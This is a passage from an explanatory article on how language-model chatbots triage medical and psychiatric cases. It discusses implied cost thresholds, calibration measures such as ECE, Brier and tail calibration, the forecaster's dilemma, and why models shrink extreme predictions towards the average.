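*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used this reasoning to reinterpret the Mount Sinai test. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which has its own consumer health assistant, Copilot Health. The lead author did the research while interning at Microsoft. The researchers have published their data and code.

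They ran the Mount Sinai vignettes through six models at three reasoning settings each. In one query, they asked only for the probability that the patient needed the emergency room now. They left out costs and actions so that the number would reflect the model's assessment and not a decision already made. In a separate query, they asked for a yes or no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency room.

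Comparing the two answers over many cases gives an implied cost ratio. If a model says yes whenever its own probability is above 0.3 and no whenever it is below, its threshold is 0.3 and its implied ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Actual decisions are less tidy, so the researchers fitted a curve, using a method from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* For a yes-or-no decision it comes down to

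log(chance of yes / chance of no) = p × (cost of a miss) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

The fit finds the two costs that make the observed decisions most likely. The model's threshold is the value of p at which the right-hand side is zero and the model answers yes half the time. Only the ratio of the costs is meaningful, because doubling both costs and the randomness in the model's answers would produce the same behaviour. For most models, between 80% and 100% of decisions matched the recovered rule.

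The main comparison used 576 of the 960 original prompts, 64 of them emergencies. It excluded prompts for which physicians had accepted either seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours or going to the emergency room. The probabilities from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, so all four ranked the emergencies near the top. ChatGPT Health, which reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, caught only 48% of the same emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Without any instructions about the relative harm of missed emergencies and false alarms, the larger models caught 94–100%, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. Yamin and colleagues infer that the differences come mostly from the models' implicit preferences and much less from their ability to recognise an emergency.

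### Telling the model what the errors cost

If an unstated preference causes the missed emergencies, stating a different preference should reduce them. Yamin and colleagues added costs to the decision prompt, for example 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and told the model to minimise the expected cost. They tried seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

With ratios of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to the emergency room, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Across all the models, the prompts shifted decisions across most of the range from very few referrals to nearly 100% sensitivity. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. The other GPT models and the DeepSeek models did so when they reasoned before answering.

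Without reasoning, the implied ratios of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models stayed in a narrow range however much the prompt changed. The ratios of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the prompt specified an extreme ratio such as 100:1. Giving the threshold directly ("decide YES if that probability is at least 0.09") produced similar results.

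Models did worse on other tests of the same ability. In their earlier study, Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout four diagnostic tasks, including heart disease and infant crying. All three models struggled to adopt the costs in the prompt and to describe the costs that their own decisions implied. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let ten models answer or skip questions from three benchmarks. A right answer earned 1 point, skipping earned 0 and a wrong answer incurred a stated penalty of up to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident (10/11), by the same reasoning as the referral threshold. The models still answered almost every question.

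GPT-5-mini was one of the ten, so its good response to error penalties in the triage test may not carry over to other tasks. Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores on the hardest benchmark. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. That is still worse than skipping every question, because the model's stated confidence was too high.

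### Good ranking with poor calibration

The models in the triage test ranked the cases well, but Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. This makes the implied cost ratios harder to interpret, because they depend on those probabilities. Suppose a model understates every risk by a factor of ten and refers patients whose stated risk is above 0.05. Its implied ratio is 19:1, which looks very cautious, but it refers only patients whose true risk is above 0.5, which corresponds to a ratio of 1:1.

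When nobody mentioned costs, the models' implied ratios favoured safety moderately to strongly. Yet the researchers place ChatGPT Health near the opposite extreme, strongly avoiding unnecessary referrals. They had no probabilities from ChatGPT Health, so they judged its position from its sensitivity and false-alarm rate against the physicians' labels. Probabilities that are too low may explain the difference, because a tool can be cautious by its own probabilities and still appear reluctant to refer patients when judged against those labels.

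The researchers propose choosing the threshold from cases that experts have already reviewed. A hospital would supply a modest sample of local cases and specify how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. For each model, a program would then find the cut-off that minimizes the total harm from both kinds of error on that sample. If a model's risk estimates are ten times too low, the program will choose a cut-off about ten times lower. This does not correct the probabilities, and it works only while the ranking stays good and the relation between predicted and true risk stays stable. The researchers also chose and scored their best cut-offs on the same vignettes, so the published results are probably better than a hospital would get with new patients.

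### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, by Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues, found errors in the other direction. Two of its authors are Microsoft employees who own company stock, and Weilnhammer is a contractor there. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings.

Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with danger to dependents. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette at each of four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours, and emergency. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each vignette into a long message that contained all the relevant facts, written as if by the patient or somebody close to them.

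| Correct level | Accuracy | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine care | 46.2% | not possible | 53.8% |
| B: within a week | 19.6% | 0% | 80.4% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 0% | 47.6% |
| D: emergency | 94.4% | 5.5% | not possible |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). This rate pools all the answers, while the accuracies are averages over the chatbots, so the figures for level D don't quite add up to 100%. Of all 786 errors, 763 (97%) overstated the urgency. Accuracy was lowest at an intermediate level and highest for emergencies, the reverse of the "inverted U" in the Mount Sinai test. Four of the chatbots got every level B case wrong.

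The labels may account for some of the errors at level B. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and any two agreed on a vignette only 63% of the time. They reached a clear consensus on eleven of the level B vignettes, and for five of those the consensus was level C. But level B still had the lowest accuracy, at 29%, when Weilnhammer and colleagues scored the chatbots against the clear consensus labels. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the four levels from the prompt and asked for one sentence of advice, so the answer format is unlikely to be the cause.

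The researchers first compared each chatbot's ranking of the cases with the correct one, to find out whether the chatbots misjudged which cases were more urgent or only drew the lines between levels in different places. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged only from 0.79 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, and the two were only weakly related. A chatbot could therefore put the cases in nearly the right order and still give most of them the wrong level.

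The researchers then fitted a relabelling rule for each chatbot. For example, a rule might change all of a chatbot's C answers to B. The rules could merge or shift levels but could never place a case above one the chatbot had rated more urgent. The researchers fitted the rules on the original messages and applied them unchanged to new messages that GPT-5.4 had written from the same vignettes. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%. It improved for all 13 chatbots that were still available, and none of them caught fewer emergencies than before.

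A gain of this size from moving the thresholds alone is good evidence that their original placement caused much of the over-triage. But the new messages described the same 112 patients, so the rules could be overfitted to those cases. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the rules would work on new patients.

Relabelling helps less with the missed emergencies. The chatbots rated all 23 as C, so a rule can catch them only by turning every C into a D. For the eight chatbots that missed any, this would also turn 154 correct C answers into false alarms, along with roughly 130 or more level B cases that they had rated C. That is at least 12 false alarms for each additional emergency found, so the change would not be worthwhile even for a service with a cost ratio of 10, assuming emergencies were as common among its patients as in this test.

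### Which misses a threshold can explain

Two findings support the claim that under-triage is mainly a matter of threshold. Capable models change their referrals when the prompt changes the consequences of errors, which would be hard to explain if they could not recognise the patients at risk. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more (a correlation of −0.73), as expected if they had similar knowledge but different cut-offs.

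For ChatGPT Health, however, the evidence is weaker than an AUROC of 0.95–0.99 suggests. The 64 emergencies are all variants of two patients, one with asthma and one with DKA, and the 512 non-emergencies come from 16 other scenarios. The AUROC therefore shows that the models ranked two patients above most of 16 others. Yamin and colleagues also analysed a larger set of 1,248 prompts, in which the same four models had AUROCs of 0.88–0.94. But for 448 of the 640 prompts counted as emergencies in that set, physicians would also have accepted seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

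The researchers note that, at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Changing the threshold cannot close this gap, because it only moves a tool along its own curve, and ChatGPT Health was below GPT-5-mini's curve. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have followed any consistent trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. The gap was much smaller on the larger set. They also could not test ChatGPT Health directly, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions. GPT-5-mini is a stand-in, although its decisions agreed with ChatGPT Health's published answers more often than the other models' decisions did.

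Changes in format are also hard to explain with one threshold. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the answer format for their own asthma case from free text to letters, three models mostly stopped recommending emergency care, although the patient's risk and the seriousness of the two errors had not changed. The format could have changed the threshold, but then the relative weight it implies for the two errors would depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

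Experiments inside smaller models suggest that information about the right answer may instead weaken before the model responds. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three open models as they read the Mount Sinai vignettes. The classifiers could identify cases for which the emergency room was an accepted answer, with AUROCs of 0.95–1.00 in either format. The same information was weaker at the point where the model picks a letter. If it is lost before the model answers, a lower cut-off can't restore it and will mostly add false alarms.

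Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model. It caught 65 of 144 hazardous cases (45%), while a classifier trained on its internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.98. That AUROC is probably inflated, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would reach about 0.83. The researchers also pushed the model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when it catches a hazard. The strongest push corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

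The missed psychiatric emergencies came from only 9 of the 28 emergency vignettes, and two of those account for more than half of the misses. In one, seven chatbots gave a C to a patient with panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe alone. In the other, five chatbots under-triaged a person with dementia and sudden delirium. The chatbots' explanations often described how ill the patient was, then cited the absence of a suicide plan, violence or another standard sign of an emergency. The chatbots seem to have given those few signs too much weight, which is a fault in ranking. A threshold could also explain the misses if these patients were the least severe of the 28, but that seems less likely.

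A few answers fit neither account, because they gave correct assessments with labels that contradicted them. Llama 4 Maverick described the risk as immediate but gave a C to a patient who had tried to force his way into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife. Two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care for a confused man found on a main road in freezing weather, but labelled the case C.

The size of an error can help distinguish these explanations. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports on 10,030 real emergency-department cases, scored on a scale where level 1 is the most urgent. One system, PLT, under-triaged 67.1% of the level 1 patients, but almost always by one level, which is what a slightly misplaced cut-off would produce. Another, rPLT, under-triaged 85.1% and put 45.1% at level 3 or lower. A misplaced cut-off between levels 1 and 2 can't account for errors of two or more levels.

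Misplaced thresholds are therefore a good explanation for most of the over-triage in the psychiatric test and a plausible partial explanation for what ChatGPT Health missed. Nobody recorded the probability the tool would have given that the asthma patient needed emergency care, so it is unclear whether a misplaced threshold explains how it handled that case. A high probability would point to the threshold, while a low one would suggest that the tool failed to detect the danger.

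## Calibration in the tail

The cost formula for a decision threshold assumes that a tool's probabilities are calibrated. Evaluators usually check this with a few numbers averaged over all cases. Because emergencies are a small share of most caseloads, those numbers can look good even when the tool's highest probabilities are badly wrong.

### The usual measures on a worked example

Suppose a tool gives each of 10,000 callers one of three probabilities of an emergency.

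| Callers | Forecast probability | Emergencies expected | Emergencies that occurred | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.01 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 90 | 90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | | 230 | 270 | 0.027 |

The forecasts are right for 9,900 callers and much too low for the 100 at greatest risk.

A *calibration curve* plots observed frequency against forecast probability. The first two groups lie on the diagonal, where frequency and probability are equal, and the third lies far above it. If a tool gives many different probabilities, the evaluator first has to group or smooth them, and the shape of the curve depends partly on the method used.

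The simplest summary is the ratio of observed to expected emergencies, here 270/230, or 1.17. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts are too low on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If the tool had also overstated the risk of the other 9,900 callers by 0.4 percentage points, the expected count would have been about 40 too high for them and 40 too low for the callers at the top, and the ratio would have been almost exactly 1.

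The *calibration intercept* and *calibration slope* come from fitting a straight line to the log odds:

log(o / (1 − o)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the forecast and o the observed frequency. The intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and a positive value again means that the forecasts are too low on average. The slope is the value of b when both can vary. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. In the example the intercept is 0.19 and the slope 1.25. Both point in the right direction, but a straight line can't describe a tool that is right in two groups and wrong in the third. Correcting the forecasts with the fitted line would raise the top group only to 0.71, and it would push the middle group, which was right, from 0.10 to 0.14.

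The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps between forecast and frequency, weighting each group by its size. With n callers in a group and N in total,

ECE = sum over groups of (n/N) × |p − o|.

The first two groups add nothing to the ECE. The top group adds 100/10,000 × 0.4 = 0.004. A tool that was wrong by 0.4 percentage points for every caller would have the same ECE, but few people would worry about an error that small.

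The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, cite Murphy (1973) for separating the two. If everyone in a group has the same forecast, and ō is the base rate,

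Brier score = sum of (n/N)(p − o)² − sum of (n/N)(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate, so a tool scores better when it separates high-risk callers from low-risk ones. The third depends only on the base rate and equals the score of a tool that gives everyone the average risk. In the example, the Brier score is 0.0016 − 0.0084 + 0.0263 = 0.0195. Getting the top group exactly right would lower it only to 0.0179.

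The harm from this error depends on how people use the number. With a referral threshold of 0.09, all 100 callers in the top group are referred anyway. But a hospital that reserves beds according to the forecasts will prepare for 50 of these patients and receive 90. A dispatcher with one ambulance may send it to someone else with a stated risk of 0.6.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the calibration curve with confidence intervals, because a model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others, which cannot be seen in a summary number. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, ADNEX had a good AUROC (0.91) and a good calibration slope (0.93). Yet 434 of the tumours were malignant, 23% more than the model's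 probabilities implied, and nearly the whole curve lay above the diagonal.

### Small groups look worse than they are

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a gap at the top of the scale, where there are few cases. The ECE averages absolute gaps, so chance errors above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives ten patients a probability of 0.5, the observed frequency will differ from 0.5 by about 12 percentage points on average, just by chance. With 100 patients the expected gap is about 4 points, so the 40-point gap in the example is far too large to be due to chance.

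Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, measured this effect on data from a trial of 40,830 heart-attack patients. They built a model of the risk of dying within 30 days and tested it on samples of different sizes. Its average calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, was 13.0 per thousand on samples of 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand on samples of 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown an error of about 12.0 per thousand on samples of 500.

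The researchers propose several corrections. The one that usually removed the most bias assumes that the true calibration errors are a scaled-down copy of the observed ones, and finds the scale at which these errors plus noise would produce the observed average. They mainly worry that a small ethnic group will seem to get worse forecasts merely because it is small, but the same applies to the most severe cases. Even if a tool is equally well calibrated for 50 critical patients and 5,000 patients with mild cases, its measured calibration error will tend to be larger for the critical patients.

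### Occurrence and severity beyond a threshold

In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) propose a check for extreme outcomes. They have in mind weather forecasts that give a probability for every possible value of a numerical outcome, such as millimetres of rain. The evaluator picks a high threshold, say 15 mm in a day, and asks two questions.

One check is whether the threshold is exceeded as often as forecast. The evaluator adds up each day's forecast probability of more than 15 mm of rain, then divides the number of days that exceeded 15 mm by that sum. This *occurrence ratio* should be close to 1. A ratio of 2 means heavy rain came twice as often as forecast.

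The other is whether the forecasts get the severity right on the days when the threshold is exceeded. Suppose that a forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 15 mm and a 2% chance of more than 30 mm, and that exactly 30 mm fell. Of the 10% that the forecast placed above 15 mm, it placed four-fifths below 30 mm, so this day gets a value of 0.8. In general, if F(x) is the forecast probability of an amount up to x, t is the threshold and y is the amount that fell,

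z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If the forecasts describe severity correctly, the values of z from many such days will spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, extreme rain tends to be worse than forecast, which means the forecasts' tails are too light.

*Tail calibration* requires both conditions, and Allen and colleagues' strict definition requires them to hold ever more closely as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. A forecaster can meet either condition without meeting the other. Doubling every probability above the threshold leaves the values of z unchanged, but the occurrence ratio falls to one half. A forecaster can also expect the right total number of extreme days while assigning them to the wrong days and understating how severe they are.

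Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee any of this. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, with the numbers rescaled, the wind speed each day is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 metres per second. Each day a forecaster tosses a coin and announces either "evenly spread from 0 to 20" or "evenly spread from 10 to 30". A standard check records where each outcome falls within its forecast range. Outcomes always fall in the upper half of the first range or the lower half of the second. Over many days their positions are spread evenly across the forecast range, so the forecaster passes.

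But the wind exceeds 19 on only 10% of days. The first forecast gives this a 5% chance and the second a 55% chance, an average of 30%. The occurrence ratio is therefore one-third, and anyone who relied on the forecasts would prepare for three times as many storms as occur.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the raw forecasts that differ mainly in the shape they assume for the distribution of rain. Both were much more reliable overall than the raw forecasts. The one based on a logistic distribution was about 1% better on the usual average score, so someone choosing by that score alone would have picked it. But its tails were far too light, which made it seriously wrong about heavy rain. The other, based on a distribution designed for extremes,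 was well calibrated overall and much better in the tail. At 15 mm its severity forecasts fitted well (p = 0.83), but it didn't pass the test of occurrence (p = 0.04).

More complex models don't solve the problem by themselves. Wessel and colleagues tried three kinds of model for British wind speeds, from simple formulas to neural networks, and none was calibrated for extreme winds. Training them to predict extreme winds better made their other forecasts worse.

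### From rainfall to urgency levels

Urgency levels have an order, as rainfall amounts do, so part of the method carries over. The ChatGPT Health test uses four levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency room now). A hypothetical tool gives each patient a probability for every level. Across 1,000 patients, its probabilities of C or D add up to 100, and it always divides them 60% to C and 40% to D. If 100 patients actually need C or D, the occurrence ratio at that threshold is 1. But if 60 of those patients need D, compared with the 40 predicted, the tool understates how sick they are, even though it correctly predicts how many need care within two days. For levels, comparing the predicted and actual shares in this way replaces the check on z, which assumes that outcomes vary continuously.

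The top level of a scale does not distinguish between degrees of severity. The category "rain above 15 mm" includes both 16 mm and 160 mm, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other. Likewise, level D includes both a slowly worsening asthma attack and a cardiac arrest. A tool could be calibrated for D as a whole while giving probabilities that are too low for one kind of emergency and too high for another, and no one could detect these errors from the labels alone.

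The strict definition doesn't carry over either, because its threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. Allen and colleagues prove that a continuous forecast can meet it only if the outcome has no chance of landing exactly on that maximum, but on an urgency scale a good share of patients are at the maximum, D. Wessel and colleagues use a version with a fixed threshold, which suits urgency levels better. Extreme-value theory, which weather forecasters use to estimate the chance of floods larger than any on record, also needs outcomes measured in units, whereas the gap between C and D can't be compared with the gap between B and C.

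If there are only two outcomes, emergency or not, the occurrence ratio is the ratio of observed to expected emergencies. For the 10,000 callers it is 1.17, but it could have been 1 even with the same error in the group with the highest forecasts. To find the error, the evaluator has to split the callers by forecast and calculate the ratio within each group. For the top group, it is 90/50, or 1.8. Allen and colleagues describe a stricter form of tail calibration that works this way. It needs many more cases, since each group must contain enough extreme outcomes to count.

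Checking calibration requires probabilities, so it can't be done for a tool that gives only a letter or a place in a queue. A confidence rating is little help if it is high even for missed emergencies, as it was with the psychiatric chatbots.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing a tool only on known emergencies is misleading, because a tool that always answers "emergency" will get a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that selecting cases by their outcome can also make a deliberately biased forecaster look better than an ideal one.

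In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know and a random part, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster reports the knowable part. The "extremist" reports the same number plus 2.5, which is a huge exaggeration because the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. A third forecaster knows nothing and always predicts the average.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
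|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has by far the largest error over all outcomes but the smallest on the extreme ones. Very high outcomes are usually due partly to chance, which no forecaster could have foreseen. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast was on average 0.67, while the extremist's was 3.17, which is slightly closer.

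Suppose that 100 triage patients look alike, that 30 of them have an emergency, and that nothing in their messages shows which. A calibrated tool gives each of them a 30% chance of an emergency. An evaluator who later looks only at the 30 emergencies will find that the tool gave every one of them a low probability, and may conclude that it underestimates danger. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how judging forecasters only after disasters rewards them for exaggerating the chance of disaster, because nobody checks their false alarms.

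Under-triage rates for emergencies don't account for false alarms. ChatGPT Health's 51.6% comes from emergencies alone, so a tool that answered D to every message would have scored a perfect 0%. The problem would have shown up in the rest of the Mount Sinai test, where the tool would have sent every home-care patient to the emergency room. Sensitivity is still worth measuring, provided that the false-alarm rate from the same test is reported with it.

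The strength of the effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on extreme outcomes alone. A textbook stroke is predictable in this sense, so missing one is a real failure however the evaluator selected the case. A test of ambiguous early presentations that later turned out badly is much easier to misread.

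Selecting patients by the forecast avoids the problem. An evaluator can fairly take all the patients to whom a tool gave at least a 50% chance of an emergency and count how many had one, because the tool's own information determined which patients were included. The top group in the table of 10,000 callers was selected this way.

### Threshold-weighted scores

Some evaluators want a single score that emphasises extremes and still rewards honest probabilities. Counting each emergency several times brings back the dilemma in a milder form. Suppose emergencies count ten times as much as other cases in the Brier score, and a patient's true risk is 30%. The tool then gets its best expected score by reporting 81% (3 / 3.7). Lerch and colleagues show that, in general, if the weight depends on the outcome, the best strategy is to multiply the true probabilities by the weights and rescale them to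 sum to 1. The extra harm of a missed emergency should instead lower the threshold for referral, which makes referral more likely without distorting the probability.

A *threshold-weighted score* puts the weights on the boundaries between outcomes and keeps every case in the test. For the four urgency levels there are three boundaries: B or higher, C or higher, and D. At each one the tool has stated a probability, and the patient either reached that level or didn't, so the evaluator can calculate a Brier score. The total is

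score = sum over boundaries of w × (forecast probability of reaching the level − 1 if the patient reached it, or 0 if not)².

To focus on emergencies, the evaluator gives the D boundary a high weight and the others little or none. Rainfall has a boundary at every possible amount, so the sum becomes an integral.

The 100 similar patients show the difference. The figures are average Brier scores at the D boundary, and lower is better.

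| Cases scored | Tool that says 30% | Tool that says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 emergencies only | 0.49 | 0 |
| All 100 patients | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The 70 patients without an emergency stay in the test, so the tool that always predicts an emergency is penalized for each of them. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score that counted only boundaries in the top 5% ranked the three forecasters correctly (lower is better): 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the one who always predicts the average, and 0.575 for the extremist.

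But the first two are very close, so a tool that uses a lot of information about individual patients may score hardly better in the tail than one that uses none. Weighting doesn't add information. In several of the simulations, tests based on weighted scores were no better at identifying the correct forecast than a test based on an unweighted score. Allen and colleagues cite a more basic limit from Brehmer and Strokorb (2019): for any score that rewards honest forecasts, some forecast with the wrong tail will score almost as well as the true distribution. Weighted scores are useful for comparing tools, but the occurrence and severity checks are still needed to find out whether the tail is wrong, and in which direction.

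### Five models and a constant forecast

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how far these measures can disagree. It compared Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a list of named options, with four general-purpose models whose reasoning was switched off or kept to a minimum. At each of 135 points across 62 reconstructed cases, each model gave probabilities for four actions: ask for clarification, or recommend self-care, nonurgent care or urgent care. The action with the highest probability counted as the model's choice.

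The researchers also scored a constant forecast that used no information about the patient. It gave each of the four actions a probability equal to its frequency in a separate set of cases. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all four actions, so a forecast of 25% for each scores 0.75. Macro-F1, for which higher is better, combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each action and averages the results over the four.

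| Model | Brier score | Macro-F1 | Calibration error | Urgent care chosen when needed (of 26) | Clarification chosen when needed (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.610 | 0.461 | 0.226 | 22 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.630 | 0.510 | 0.133 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT Sol | 0.632 | 0.564 | 0.241 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT Luna | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.203 | 25 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.793 | 0.416 | 0.317 | 24 | 0 |
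| Constant forecast | 0.730 | 0.131 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |

Jev had the best Brier score but ranked fourth of the five models on F1 for choosing actions. Van Calster et al. advise against F1 because it can reward wrong probabilities, but Jev also ranked fourth on accuracy, at 53.3%. It missed four of the 26 urgent cases and recommended self-care for two of those. GPT Sol found all 26 with a slightly worse Brier score (0.632, against 0.610 for Jev). Anyone choosing between the two by Brier score would have picked Jev, which missed more urgent cases. The difference in Brier score is small for 62 cases, and You et al. give no confidence interval for it.

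The constant forecast had by far the lowest calibration error, 0.009, but it never recommended urgent care. Calibration error compares the probability given to the chosen action with how often that choice was right. The constant forecast always gave nonurgent care a probability of 36.5%, and nonurgent care was right 35.6% of the time. The measure also favors the constant forecast because its 135 answers all fall in one group, while the models' answers are divided among as many as ten, some so small that chance alone produces gaps between probability and accuracy.

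The last column concerns deferral. When a patient hadn't said enough, nearly all the models recommended care anyway. You et al. then separately asked Jev to answer yes or no to whether the information was sufficient to recommend care. Jev now recognized 36 of the 37 points where it was insufficient. But it also asked for clarification at 53 or 54 of the 98 points where the information was sufficient, depending on how the question was worded, so only about 40% of its requests were necessary.

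The Brier scores for the two forms of this question were 0.215 and 0.276, both worse than a constant forecast's 0.199. Jev's probabilities were too high on average, and a higher threshold helped. The researchers chose the threshold using a different group of patients, so that Jev would ask for clarification at no more than 10% of the points where that group had given sufficient information. With that threshold, an earlier run of the question caught 26 of the 37 gaps in the second group but raised false alarms at 15 of the 98 points where the information was sufficient. That rate of 15% was above the 10% limit. Rewording the question also changed 15 to 17 of the 135 decisions for the same patients and information.

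## Why models misjudge extreme cases

Moving a threshold helps only if a model already scores dangerous cases above mild ones. A model can give a dangerous case a low score for at least five reasons: it learned from few severe examples, treatment made dangerous cases look safe in its training data, the case belongs to an unlabelled subgroup, the case lacks a textbook sign, or a measurement is missing or wrong. Simulations directly show the effect of having few severe examples, and researchers have measured the effect of unlabelled subgroups using real X-rays. The evidence for the other three reasons is less direct.

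### Shrinkage towards the average

Most prediction models learn by minimising an error averaged over all training cases. If severe cases are rare and hard to identify, predictions close to the average give the lowest error.

Suppose that 90 of 100 patients have a severity of 2 and the other ten have a severity of 8. The model knows only the result of a test, which is positive for 8 of the ten severe patients and 18 of the 90 mild ones. A least-squares regression predicts the average severity for each test result:

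positive: (8 × 8 + 18 × 2) / 26 = 3.8

negative: (2 × 8 + 72 × 2) / 74 = 2.2

No patient gets a prediction near 8. The table compares the regression with a rule that makes more extreme predictions, 8 after a positive test and 2 after a negative one.

| Mean squared error | 90 mild patients | 10 severe patients | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold rule (8 or 2) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Regression (3.8 or 2.2) | 0.7 | 20.6 | 2.7 |

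The regression is much better on average but much worse for the severe patients. If half of the patients were severe, the prediction after a positive result on the same test would be 6.8.

This amount of shrinkage is correct, because the 26 patients who test positive have an average severity of 3.8. The severe ones look underestimated because the evaluator selected them by outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma. But a model can also shrink its predictions more than its information justifies. Many models penalise large coefficients to avoid fitting noise in small samples. In this example, a penalty that halves the effect of the test lowers the prediction after a positive result too far, to 3.2. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the same penalty gives 3.7, so most of the error here comes from having too few examples.

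An evaluator can tell excessive shrinkage from insufficient patient information by grouping patients by prediction. If patients with a prediction of 3.2 have an average severity of 3.8, the model has shrunk its predictions too far, and more examples of severe cases or a weaker penalty should help. If the two numbers match, the model needs better information about each patient.

Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, give a general version of the argument. Take predictions that are right on average at every level of severity, and shrink them all towards the mean by a proportion c. The mean squared error falls if

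c < (2 − 2R²) / (2 − R²),

where R² is the usual measure of how much of the variation a model explains. At R² = 0.5, any shrinkage up to two-thirds lowers the error.

Lee and Chen also trained four standard methods on simulated data. In the simplest setting, predictions for new cases rose by only 0.25 to 0.61 units for each one-unit rise in the true outcome. They then modified two of the methods to force the average prediction to be right both above and below the mean. This removed most of the compression but raised the typical error from 0.54 to 0.64 in one method and from 0.56 to 0.68 in the other. Lee and Chen call the compression a bias, but even a perfectly calibrated model would show some of it, because they measure how predictions change with outcomes rather than how outcomes change with predictions.

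But missing information can't be the whole explanation. *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions* (2020) reports the same pattern in random forests even when the inputs fully determine the outcomes. A random forest predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar training cases, and the cases most similar to the most extreme one are all less extreme.

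### Language models and the middle of the scale

The regression argument doesn't apply directly to a chatbot, which learns mainly from text and not by minimising squared error on triage cases. Even so, some language models avoid the ends of a scale.

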